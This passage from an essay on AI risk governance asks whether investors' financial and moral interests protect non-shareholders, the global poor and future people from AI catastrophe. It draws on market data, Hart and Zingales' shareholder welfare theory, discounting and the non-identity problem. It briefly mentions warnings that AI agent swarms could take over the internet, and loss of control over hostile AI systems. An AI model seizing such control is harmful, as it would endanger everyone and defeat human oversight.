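| ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment | −6% |
| AMD, a chip designer | −4% |
| Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX, which gets part of its business from AI | −2% |
| S&P 500 index | −0.5% |
| Adobe, a software company | +5.3% |
| Autodesk, a software company | +7.8% |

More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Adobe and Autodesk had lost value earlier because investors feared that AI products would take their customers, so a slowdown was good news for them. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that some large AI developers also gained, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each up between 1% and 2% that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect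 returns on the ones they already had. Chipmakers would then lose orders for new data centres.

These figures fit one part of the investor argument well. Someone who owned only SoftBank lost over twenty times as large a share of their investment as someone who owned the whole index. Even if the proposed slowdown caused the entire fall, diversified investors have less to lose from restraint than the owners of particular AI firms.

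The AI news was almost certainly not the only reason the S&P 500 fell by about half a percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also reports that oil rose above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which delayed a large payout for SoftBank. A half-percent move is also ordinary. The index fell by 0.52% the next day, when investors were worried about interest rates, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026).

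Even a clean measurement of the fall in share prices would be hard to interpret. A slowdown could lower share prices by reducing AI companies' profits and raise them by reducing the chance of catastrophe. If traders considered both effects, the fall suggests that they thought the slowdown would cost shareholders slightly more than it saved. If they considered only profits, the fall doesn't account for the benefit of lower risk. A slowdown that cost an index investor 0.5% of their holdings would be worth it if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than half a percentage point, but one day's prices don't show whether anybody made that calculation.

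Amodei's essay was also news about the danger, since it warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. Some investors may have sold because they believed the warning, and others because they expected a slowdown. Many probably expected neither a takeover nor a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the need for government checks, and Luria pointed out that the companies had not agreed to stop training models. If traders saw only a one-in-ten chance of a real slowdown, an actual one could move prices about ten times as much as they moved that Monday.

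The fall on 14 September was worth roughly $0.3 trillion, and much larger movements followed within weeks. The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October, then lost about $8 trillion in six weeks as investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. It recovered about $3 trillion in one day when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive.

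## Non-investors and the global poor

A non-investor is a person who owns no shares, either directly or through a pension or fund. When the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion in the autumn of 2026, a non-investor farming in Malawi lost nothing directly, and if her harvest had failed that month, the index would not have moved. The investor argument gives AI firms a reason to avoid harming her only if the harm would cost investors money or trouble their consciences. How well this protects her depends on who owns shares, where the companies they own do business, and how much shareholders care about people like her.

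### Who owns shares

Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* reports that 62% of American adults owned stock in 2025, counting individual shares, mutual funds and retirement accounts. In Gallup's combined surveys for 2024 and 2025, 87% of adults in households earning $100,000 or more owned stock, compared with 28% in households earning less than $50,000. The rate was 70% among white adults, 53% among Black adults and 38% among Hispanic adults.

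Many of these people own very little. The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of company and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of these shares in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to another Federal Reserve series. The AI boom has made these holdings more valuable. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks reached a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025.

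Worldwide, the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. People in the poorest half have about $7,550 each on average (Bloomberg, *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds*, 2025). These figures include all kinds of wealth, and most of a poor household's wealth is probably a house, some land or a few animals, so share ownership is almost certainly even more unequal.

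Pensions make many people in rich countries investors, but they reach few people in the poorest ones. The *World Social Protection Report 2020–22*, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimates that 84.3% of the labour force in Europe and Central Asia paid into a pension scheme in 2020 or the latest year available, compared with 54.7% in Asia and the Pacific, 29.2% in the Arab states and 13.4% in Africa. Even these figures overstate how many people have a stake in the stock market, because many state schemes pay pensioners from current contributions and own few or no shares. Only 23.2% of older people in low-income countries receive a pension of any kind, according to another ILO study reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

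### Counting people through investors' losses

A proxy is a person or quantity through which someone else's interests count indirectly. The farmer's proxy depends on how the investor argument measures what investors want. If the measure is portfolio value, harm to her counts when it lowers the value of what investors own (the loss proxy). If the measure is shareholder welfare, harm to her counts when shareholders care about it (the sympathy proxy).

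To see how the loss proxy works, suppose Ledger can release a model under either of two safety plans. Plan A leaves a small chance of a disaster in a region of 500 million people, whose companies make up 1% of the world's market value. Plan B leaves the same chance of a disaster in a region of 50 million people, whose companies make up 10%. Either disaster would kill everyone in the region, destroy its companies and leave the rest of the world unharmed.

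| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would die | 500 million | 50 million |
| Region's share of world market value | 1% | 10% |
| Loss to a fund with $1 billion in a global index | $10 million | $100 million |
| Fund's loss per death | $0.02 | $2 |

The fund should prefer Plan A, even though ten times as many people would die if things went wrong. This is because each person in the richer region counts 100 times as much in its accounts as each person in the poorer one.

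The effects of a real disaster would spread across borders. The richer region might depend on the poorer one for metals or food, and its companies would then lose money too. But 100 is a reasonable figure. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examines the thirty largest exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on a stock exchange) that BlackRock manages. North America and Europe have 14% of the world's people and 85% of these funds' assets, while Africa and the Middle East have 26% of the people and 1% of the assets. Assets per inhabitant are thus roughly 160 times higher in North America and Europe.

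Companies based in rich countries also earn money in poor ones, so Tallarita traced where the funds' companies make their sales. North America and Europe accounted for 66% of revenues, and Africa and the Middle East for 3%, which lowers the ratio to about 40 to 1. In a shorter article, Tallarita (2022) looked at a Vanguard fund that holds shares in more than 4,000 companies. India produces about 5% of the world's output but accounts for only 1% of those companies' revenue.

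Within a country, too, some people's work hardly shows up in share prices. Tallarita notes that smallholders grow about 90% of Nigeria's food crops, and no stock index includes their farms. Even in the United States, listed companies employed less than 30% of private-sector workers outside farming in 2019. Workers at a family restaurant are connected to the stock market only loosely, through suppliers and customers.

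Tallarita estimated that these funds would bear less than half as much climate damage as a fund whose companies earned their revenue in proportion to each country's output. Even this estimate is probably too high, since it treats the damage as lost money. In poor countries, much of the damage will be deaths, while rich countries will mostly pay to adapt.

Impartial tests can also undervalue protection for the poor when they measure it in money. Economists often value protection by what people would pay for it, and a poor person can't pay as much as a rich one for the same reduction in danger. A government can correct for this by giving every life the same value, as US agencies generally do for Americans. A fund manager who did the same for the people in Plan A and Plan B would no longer be measuring portfolio value.

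### Kant's dog and Regan's reply

Philosophers have argued about such proxies before, mostly when discussing animals. Kant held that people have duties *concerning* animals but none *to* them. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man whose faithful dog has grown too old to work should keep it until it dies. If the man has it shot because it can no longer work, he breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages his own capacity for kindness, which he needs when dealing with people. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) likewise treats cruelty to animals as a breach of a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his sympathy with suffering.

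Tom Regan called theories like this "indirect duty" views and attacked them in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) and in a later essay with the same title. On such a view, if a neighbour kicks your dog, he wrongs you by upsetting you or damaging your property, much as if he had smashed your windscreen. Regan objected that the dog itself is wronged, because it feels the pain. He argued that an animal that can feel, want and remember has a life that goes better or worse for it, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. He also pointed out that Kant's reason for excluding animals, that they lack rational agency, would exclude human infants too.

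Another difficulty is that Kant's theory depends on a psychological claim, that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. If a man could be cruel to dogs all day and still be a gentle husband and father, Kant would have trouble saying what was wrong with the cruelty. Robert Nozick asked why the cruelty should spread to people if it were not wrong in itself and the man kept the difference between animals and people clearly in mind.

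Kant thought that we have duties concerning dogs but owe them to human beings. The loss proxy treats the farmer in roughly the same way, since Ledger would have duties concerning her but would owe them to its investors. Kant would have rejected this, because he believed that every human being is an end in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. He gave a reason for denying that animals have claims of their own, but it is hard to think of any reason why owning no shares should deprive the farmer of hers.

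A supporter who cites investors' losses only as an extra incentive does not disagree with Regan. But she needs another account of what Ledger owes the farmer, and it must give an answer in cases like Plan A and Plan B.

### Counting people through shareholders' sympathies

Plan A would horrify many shareholders, whatever it did for their returns. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, build a theory of the firm on reactions like this. They agree with Milton Friedman that executives should do what the owners want, but argue that owners are ordinary people with ethical as well as financial concerns. Someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution presumably wants the companies she partly owns to reduce it too.

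Friedman thought companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes if they liked. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, but not where the profit and the damage come from the same activity and individuals cannot cheaply undo the damage afterwards. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it would probably be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. A catastrophe is a far more extreme case, because shareholders could not undo it however much they spent.

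In their model, a company can choose a clean action or a dirty one. The dirty action makes more profit but damages other people, possibly in other countries, and none of the damage falls directly on the shareholders. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to the damage. A shareholder with a λ of 0 cares only about money, and one with a λ of 1 minds a dollar of damage to others as much as a dollar of lost profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

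*λ × d > π(dirty) − π(clean)*

where *d* is the damage and π is the company's profit from each action. The number of shares a person owns drops out, because Hart and Zingales assume that someone who owns 1% of the company feels responsible for 1% of the damage.

Say that the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean action if λ is greater than 50/60, or five-sixths. If the damage were $500, a λ of just over a tenth would be enough.

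The same condition applies to Ledger's $1 trillion step. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, investors came out $0.4 trillion ahead on average and everyone else lost $1.4 trillion. A shareholder would vote against the step if her λ were above 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. So a fairly modest concern for other people would lead her to reject a step she would support on portfolio value alone. As the risk falls towards 0.5%, the required λ rises towards 1, and at that point a shareholder who cared about everyone equally would agree with the impartial test.

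This makes the sympathy proxy much better for the farmer than the loss proxy, since harm to her can count even if it costs investors nothing. But her protection still depends on other people's feelings. Regan similarly noticed that a theory that protects animals only because people are fond of them will protect pets and baby seals well, and laboratory rats badly. The model uses a single λ for all damage, but most people probably care more about victims who live nearby or appear on the news. If shareholders' λ for Malawians fell from 0.5 to 0.1 because newspapers stopped covering them, the farmer would be less protected, even though nothing about her had changed.

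#### Polling shareholders about other people

Hart and Zingales suggest that directors could poll shareholders on important choices, for example by asking whether they would give up some returns to avoid selling tobacco to children. The philosopher Santiago Mejia (2021) objects, much as Goodpaster would, that no poll could authorise an executive to do what the shareholders may not do themselves. On this view, executives should satisfy shareholders' preferences only when they are ethically permissible. Requiring them to be legal would not be enough, because companies lobby to influence the law and the law permits many wrongs, including most lies. *Maximizing shareholder welfare* (Mejia and Bonaldi 2025) sets out principles that any theory built around shareholders would have to satisfy.

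Mejia does think executives should defer to shareholders on questions, such as abortion, where reasonable people disagree and the company's business cannot avoid the issue. The reason is that executives have no authority to settle such questions for shareholders. Even if how much risk to accept from AI is one of those questions, this reasoning doesn't give shareholders the authority to answer it for the farmer, who may have her own views about the risk.

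### Votes that follow wealth

Shareholders usually get one vote per share. If a retired nurse with 100 shares has a λ of 0.9 and a property developer with 1,000 shares has a λ of 0.1, the company will do what the developer wants. Hart and Zingales say the clean action wins if the median shareholder cares enough, but where holdings are unequal, the outcome depends on the owner of the median *share*. Among American households, that owner is well within the richest tenth. *The Complex Dualisms of Corporations and Democracy* calls shareholder democracy a "fundamentally anti-democratic pay-to-play system".

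Jones's model implied that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people. Rich shareholders are therefore not necessarily worse guardians, and a vote by wealth might produce more caution than a vote by headcount. But the farmer has no vote under this arrangement, and she cannot remove the people who vote on risks to her life.

In practice, fund managers cast many of the votes. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) calculate in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 22% of the typical S&P 500 company in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2000. Because some other shareholders don't vote, the three managers cast about 29% of the votes. They can act almost as regulators. After State Street began a campaign against boards with few women and the other two joined, 495 American companies added at least one female director.

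Hart and colleagues argue that this power lacks legitimacy with "two distinct publics", the investors whose money the managers handle and the citizens whose lives their votes affect. They think letting each investor choose how to vote would not help much, because most would not bother and the rest would mostly follow the advice of a few specialist firms. They propose instead that a random sample of a fund's investors or beneficiaries meet, deliberate and decide how the fund votes on environmental, social and political questions.

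Such an assembly could weaken the link between wealth and votes, particularly if small and large investors had the same chance of selection. Hart and colleagues expect it to make the funds more legitimate to the wider public as well as to investors. That seems plausible, since people who have to defend a position to one another may think harder about outsiders. But the lottery would still exclude the 38% of American adults who own no stock, along with nearly everyone in Malawi.

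### Amoral drift

Shareholders' concern can also lapse when they stop feeling responsible. Hart and Zingales assume that people take damage into account only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. On that assumption, a person who would vote against pollution will still pay full price for a polluter's shares if someone else has already decided to pollute. They cite two studies that fit this assumption. In one, half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share some money. In the other, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew it might be a fundraiser.

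They use this assumption to derive a theory of "amoral drift", the tendency of publicly traded companies to become indifferent to the harm they do. Their main example is a tender offer, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean. If it turns dirty, it is worth $150 million but does $60 million of damage. Its shareholders all have a λ of 0.9, so they would all vote to keep it clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $120 million. He announces that if he wins a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values it at $110 million.

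Consider a shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the company.

- If the bid fails, she does better by having offered her shares, because she can sell them for $12,000 and buy them back for $10,000.
- If the bid succeeds, she again does better by selling, because she gets $12,000 instead of $11,000.

A shareholder's decision to sell will almost certainly not determine whether the takeover succeeds, so she hardly feels responsible for the pollution. She sells, and so does everyone else. The bidder then makes the company dirty and gains $30 million, while the pollution does $60 million of damage to its victims. None of the old owners would have voted for this. A board that expects such a bid may make the company dirty itself to keep bidders away.

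There is no matching pressure in the other direction. Someone who bought a dirty company for $150 million and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million. In the model, people get no lasting satisfaction from doing the right thing, so nothing makes up for the $50 million loss. Even a buyer who did get that satisfaction might prefer to let another public-spirited person pay.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeovers of this kind have mostly ended in the United States. Courts have made it hard for a bidder to offer holdouts a much lower price, and companies have adopted defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift still continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic,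 where the pressure comes from other sources.

The theory also depends on how shareholders reason morally. Hart and Zingales consider shareholders who apply Kant's universal-law test. Each would ask what would happen if everybody sold, weigh the extra $20 million that the bidder is offering against λ times the damage, or $54 million, and refuse. The bid would then fail. Hart and Zingales doubt that people reason this way, since a world of Kantian agents would also have no free riders and nobody selling overpriced cars.

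Competition gives shareholders another excuse. They may see little point in voting for the clean action if a dirty rival would then take the company's customers and do the same damage, or worse. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. Shareholders in AI firms could easily use this excuse, because the firms are racing each other.

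### A share for everyone

A defender of the investor argument could reply that pensions have made investors of people who would never call themselves that. This is true in the United States, where a bus driver with a city pension has an indirect interest in whether markets collapse. Pension wealth there is also spread much more evenly than shares. The richest 1% hold about 12% of the savings in defined-contribution plans, where each worker has an individual account, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* and a companion Federal Reserve series. Federal Reserve figures put their share of traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income, at less than 7%.

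But the loss proxy is measured in dollars, so a person with a small pension gets little weight. If the bus driver has $20,000 in an account and a surgeon has $2 million, a fund that manages both accounts will lose a hundred times as much from the surgeon's ruin, even though the bus driver's life is not worth a hundredth of the surgeon's. If the pension is a promised amount, the city may have to pay it even if the fund's investments do badly. Some of the loss would then fall on taxpayers, including those who own no shares.

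Suppose everyone were given an equal stake in a global index fund, so that the loss proxy covered everyone. A year later, the farmer sells her stake to pay for her son's operation. On the investor-interest view, Ledger's directors would then lose their reason to avoid endangering her, apart from any loss her death might cause other shareholders. Most people would say that what Ledger owed her had not changed. If so, spreading ownership more widely improves the proxy but does not make it the ground of the duty.

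### When everyone is in danger together

Supporters can also reply that the investor argument concerns catastrophes, and a large enough catastrophe would harm rich and poor alike. Extinction would kill the farmer and wipe out the pension fund, so on that point their interests coincide.

This is right about extinction, but she still adds almost nothing to the losses that investors weigh against their profits. The poorest half of humanity owns 2% of the world's wealth. If a catastrophe were measured only by its victims' wealth, one that killed all eight billion people would be about 2% worse than one that spared the poorest four billion. A proper estimate of the difference would be somewhat higher, because companies would also lose workers and customers. But the loss would still come nowhere near doubling, and twice as many deaths ought to make a bigger difference than that.

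In a disaster short of extinction, investors can do well while many people die. In early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks, much as the investor argument would predict. But it reached a new record by August and ended 2021 almost 50% higher than it began 2020, so an index fund owner who held on through both years came out well ahead. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in those two years. Huge government spending helped prop up share prices, and another pandemic might hurt investors far more.

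Poor people also tend to have less protection against global shocks. Three in four people in the poorest countries have no social protection such as cash benefits or insurance, according to the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025*. The World Inequality Lab similarly observes that the populations that emit least are often the most exposed to climate change, while the heaviest emitters can afford to adapt.

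### Incidental protection

Another reply is that the farmer can benefit even if no one counts her interests. If Ledger cancels a dangerous training run to protect its investors, she is as safe from that run as they are. Investors can't keep this safety to themselves, just as a lighthouse owner can't hide the light from ships that haven't paid. For risks like losing control of a very capable system, this incidental protection may be most of what she could hope for, and it would be perverse to refuse it because of the motive behind it.

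How much she benefits depends on what the investors pay for. Tallarita points out that a company can respond to rising heat by cooling its own buildings, or to rising seas by moving its offices inland, which does nothing for people on the coast. Investors have no reason to prefer measures that protect everyone over those that protect only the companies they own. AI firms have similar choices. Cancelling a training run protects everyone, but hiring staff to catch misuse in English and not in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, protects some people much more than others. Meta's alleged refusal to pay for translation had the same effect.

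### Which AI harms would reach a portfolio

No one has measured how closely different AI harms would track share prices, and most of these harms have not happened. We can make rough guesses from what listed companies own and where they earn their money.

| Harm | Likely effect on a global portfolio |
|---|---|
| Human extinction, or a lasting loss of control over hostile AI systems | Total or nearly total loss |
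| AI-driven attacks on banks, power grids or data centres in rich countries | Large loss, since listed companies own or depend on them |
| A worldwide pandemic that someone designs with AI's help | Sharp fall, perhaps with a recovery while people are still dying |
| Famine, war or failing hospitals in countries with small stock markets | Small loss, unless supplies of something important stop |
| AI surveillance that helps a government persecute a minority | Little effect, or a gain for the companies that sell it |
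| Wages that collapse as AI replaces workers | Uncertain, and possibly a gain if profits rise faster than sales fall |

Alex Friedman and other supporters usually have the cases in the first two rows in mind, and the loss proxy works reasonably well for them. It works much less well for concentration of power, one of the three dangers Bengio distinguished. A small group that used AI to take over a government might respect property rights and keep taxes low. Share prices could stay steady or even rise while everyone else lost their political freedom.

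If wages fell, harm to workers could appear as a gain under the loss proxy. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI systems may become more valuable because the staff are worse off. If every company did this, sales might also suffer, since unemployed people buy less, but an investor could still gain from a change that impoverished most workers. Many of those workers would own some stock, but it would make up for only a small part of their lost pay.

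A fund could try to correct these distortions, for instance by multiplying losses in poor regions by 100 or by adding a charge for deaths that don't affect share prices. To choose the right multiplier, it would first have to decide how much the people in those regions matter, which it couldn't work out from the value of its holdings.

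## Future people

A multiplier could not help people who do not exist yet, because they own nothing to multiply. But they affect what investors' holdings are worth. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, and the profits of 2100 will come from the work and spending of people who are mostly unborn. Even an investor who plans to sell in 2040 depends on them, since the buyer will pay less if the following decades look bad. News that the economy would collapse in 2100 should therefore lower share prices now, although most of today's shareholders will be dead by then.

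Future people, too, count for an investor only indirectly, as later workers and customers of companies that someone already owns. Their contribution counts only at the price today's markets put on it.

### What a loss in 100 years counts for today

That price is usually low, because investors discount money that comes later. If an investment earns 3% a year after inflation, $52,000 set aside today will grow to about $1 million in 100 years. An investor should therefore pay no more than about $52,000 now to avoid a $1 million loss then. In general, a loss of *L* dollars in *t* years counts today as

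*L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the discount rate. The last column below shows what would follow if someone applied the same rate to lives.

| Discount rate | Present value of a $1 million loss in 100 years | Deaths in 100 years that would count as one death today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $138,000 | 7 |
| 3% | $52,000 | 19 |
| 5% | $7,600 | 132 |
| 7% | $1,150 | 868 |

Dividends tend to grow, which gives the distant future more weight in a portfolio than these figures suggest. Suppose they grow by 2% a year and investors discount them at 5%. Dividends more than 50 years away then make up about 23% of the portfolio's value, those more than 100 years away about 5.5%, and those more than 200 years away about 0.3%. The funds that stood to gain 0.3% from Ledger's run should accept an added risk of at most about 0.3%. If the same catastrophe came a century later, it would kill just as many people,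 but the funds would lose only 5.5% of their present wealth, so on portfolio value alone they should accept an added risk of up to about 5.4%.

It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest in the meantime, and an extra dollar will matter less to them if they grow richer. But interest rates and economic growth do not make a death in 2126 less bad than a death in 2026. If we discounted deaths at 5% a year, one death today would outweigh 39 billion deaths 500 years from now, about five times the number of people now alive. Someone may reasonably give less weight to a distant death because it might never happen, but that is a judgement about the odds, and it would apply just as much to an equally uncertain death next week.

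Governments blur this distinction too. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses annual discount rates of 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. Agencies apply these rates to the monetary value of the lives a policy would save. A 7% rate cuts that value roughly in half over ten years and nearly eliminates it over a century, so an official cost-benefit test can give future people almost as little weight as an investment portfolio does.

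### Owners who plan for perpetuity

A supporter of the investor argument can reply that some owners look much further ahead than the market. Universities, churches and sovereign wealth funds expect to exist in 100 years, and Kemp and colleagues listed the institution's survival among investors' reasons to prevent catastrophe.

Investors with long horizons still discount future losses, however. A university endowment that can earn 3% a year should refuse to pay more than $52,000 to avoid a $1 million loss in 2126, since investing the $52,000 would cover the loss. Its trustees will at least take the 2126 loss seriously, while a fund manager whose bonus depends on this year's returns may not. The reply is a good one when it comes to the collapse of the whole economy, which the endowment has a special reason to fear. Savings can grow only if there are still markets to invest in, so no savings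 plan could make up for the destruction of those markets.

It is less clear whose future such an owner is protecting. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a political philosopher, examines Norway's oil fund in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). The fund invests the country's oil and gas proceeds. In early 2021 it held more than $1.3 trillion, nearly $250,000 for each Norwegian, and owned 1.4% of the world's shares. The government may withdraw at most 3% of the fund's value a year, and the average return has been about 6%, so the fund should keep growing. Today's Norwegians could have spent the money on railways or paid it out to themselves, but they are saving it so that later Norwegians can live as well as they do.

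Saving money in a fund for future Norwegians goes beyond self-interest, because the people who give up the money will not be the ones who benefit from it. But Finneron-Burns argues that this is hard to justify while about 5.6 billion people live on less than $10 a day. Future Norwegians will probably be at least as rich as present ones even without the fund, so saving for them widens the gap between rich and poor and gives priority to people who already have enough. The number of future Norwegians does not justify the policy either, since at current rates of population growth it would take at least 900 years for them to outnumber today's poor.

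Norwegians might answer that a nation may put its own members first. Finneron-Burns considers a version of this view from the philosopher David Miller, and replies that a duty to compatriots is strongest when their basic needs are at stake, and Norway has already met those needs. Norwegians might also compare the fund to a parent's legacy. Parents who leave a farm to their children want to know that the children will be safe, and often feel attached to the farm. But few Norwegians feel attached to a share of the oil money, and their descendants will be comfortable anyway.

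These objections concern how a rich country spends its savings. They would not count against the fund using its votes to make AI firms more careful, which would also protect the poor. But they do show that an investor can plan centuries ahead for the benefit of only a narrow group. The fund's purpose includes a child born in Oslo in 2090, but not one born in Malawi on the same day.

A promise to look after future beneficiaries concerns how they will live if they exist, so the fund's purpose also gives its managers no reason to ensure that the child in Oslo is ever born. They have to provide for whoever is Norwegian in 2090. If there were half as many Norwegians by then and the fund were worth the same, each would have twice as much, and if there were none, the managers would not have broken their promise to anyone.

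### How far the interests of the living go

Leaving future people out may matter less in practice than it seems to, if protecting people alive today would also protect future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They are responding to longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, who often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives.

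They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the risks over the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

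They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They test the package as an American regulator would.

1. The package lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
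2. That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, they are worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their $517 billion share of the benefit would alone justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley chose these figures to be cautious. With a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

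The argument depends most on its first step, which has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend this step by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it leaves some room for error, because even on the cautious figures the package needs to prevent a catastrophe in only about one world in 1,600 to break even.

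Like Jones's model, this argument appeals to the interests of people now alive. It values every American life equally, whether or not the person owns shares, so it is not an investor argument. Self-interest has achieved little here for much the same reason as among separate investors. Anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit.

#### What a longtermist case would add

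Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that also gave great weight to future lives would act differently in three ways. It would pay for measures too expensive to pass the ordinary test. It would move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, because by Ord's estimates a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential. And it would build refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people now alive, so they do badly in a test that counts only the living.

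Shulman and Thornley expect these additions to reduce the danger only slightly, because the cheapest and most effective measures would already be in place. In their made-up example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of getting loose and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, giving a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. They also think a government that imposed heavy costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk would lose public support.

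People who want humanity to continue could still fund refuges. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for that, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. This seems a sensible policy for a democracy, but it again uses sympathy as a proxy, so future people would get only as much protection as today's citizens were willing to pay for.

So at present, dropping future people from the justification changes few of the measures a government should take first. Leaving them out matters much more when taking a risk would benefit the living, as Haven's medical run would. A consequentialist who counts only the living should favour the run, because it would save 100 million lives against an expected loss of 80 million. If she also counts one later generation of eight billion people who would otherwise have lived, the expected loss doubles to 160 million lives, and she should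 oppose the run.

### People who owe their lives to the damage

Faulting the investor argument for neglecting future people is easier than saying what anyone owes them. The main difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Large events change whom people meet and when they conceive, and so change who is born. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

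*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case from Parfit in which a community can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse afterwards. But everyone alive by then will owe their existence to that choice, because under conservation different couples would have had different children. If their lives are still worth living, the choice has not made any of them worse off.

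Suppose Ledger's run kills nobody now but leads to the release of a crop disease that still causes hunger in 2150. A woman born that year often goes hungry but is glad to be alive. If Ledger had cancelled the run, her grandparents would probably never have met and she would not have been born, so she cannot say that Ledger left her worse off. Parfit described a natural assumption that "what is bad must be bad for someone", and on that assumption it is hard to see how Ledger wronged her. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices are not wrong. Most find that conclusion harder to believe than the assumption that leads to it.

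#### Wronged without being worse off

One possible reply is that an act can wrong someone without harming them overall. The encyclopedia repeats an example about an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved the man's life but still wronged him. Perhaps Ledger likewise wrongs the woman of 2150 by violating a right, such as a right to start life in decent conditions, even though she gains overall.

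Parfit doubted this. He thought that if she is glad Ledger acted as it did, she may in effect waive her right, much as we presume an unconscious patient would consent to life-saving surgery. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) reply that we can learn from her later approval whether she is better off for existing, given that someone has wronged her, but not whether anyone has wronged her.

A second objection is that an appeal to rights may condemn too much. An enslaved couple might have a child knowing the child will be born into slavery. The child has a right not to be a slave, but it seems harsh to say the parents did wrong. Some philosophers answer that the wrong lies in exploitation. The couple gain no unfair advantage from their child, whereas Ledger's shareholders profit from a run whose burdens fall on the woman of 2150. This answer fits Ledger well, but it would not cover a firm that carelessly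 damaged the future and gained nothing.

Contractualists ask what principles a person could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we owe justification to people who will exist, and that someone could reject a principle that left her with a life barely worth living, even though the principle caused her to exist. On this view, Ledger could not defend itself to such a person by pointing out that she would not otherwise exist.

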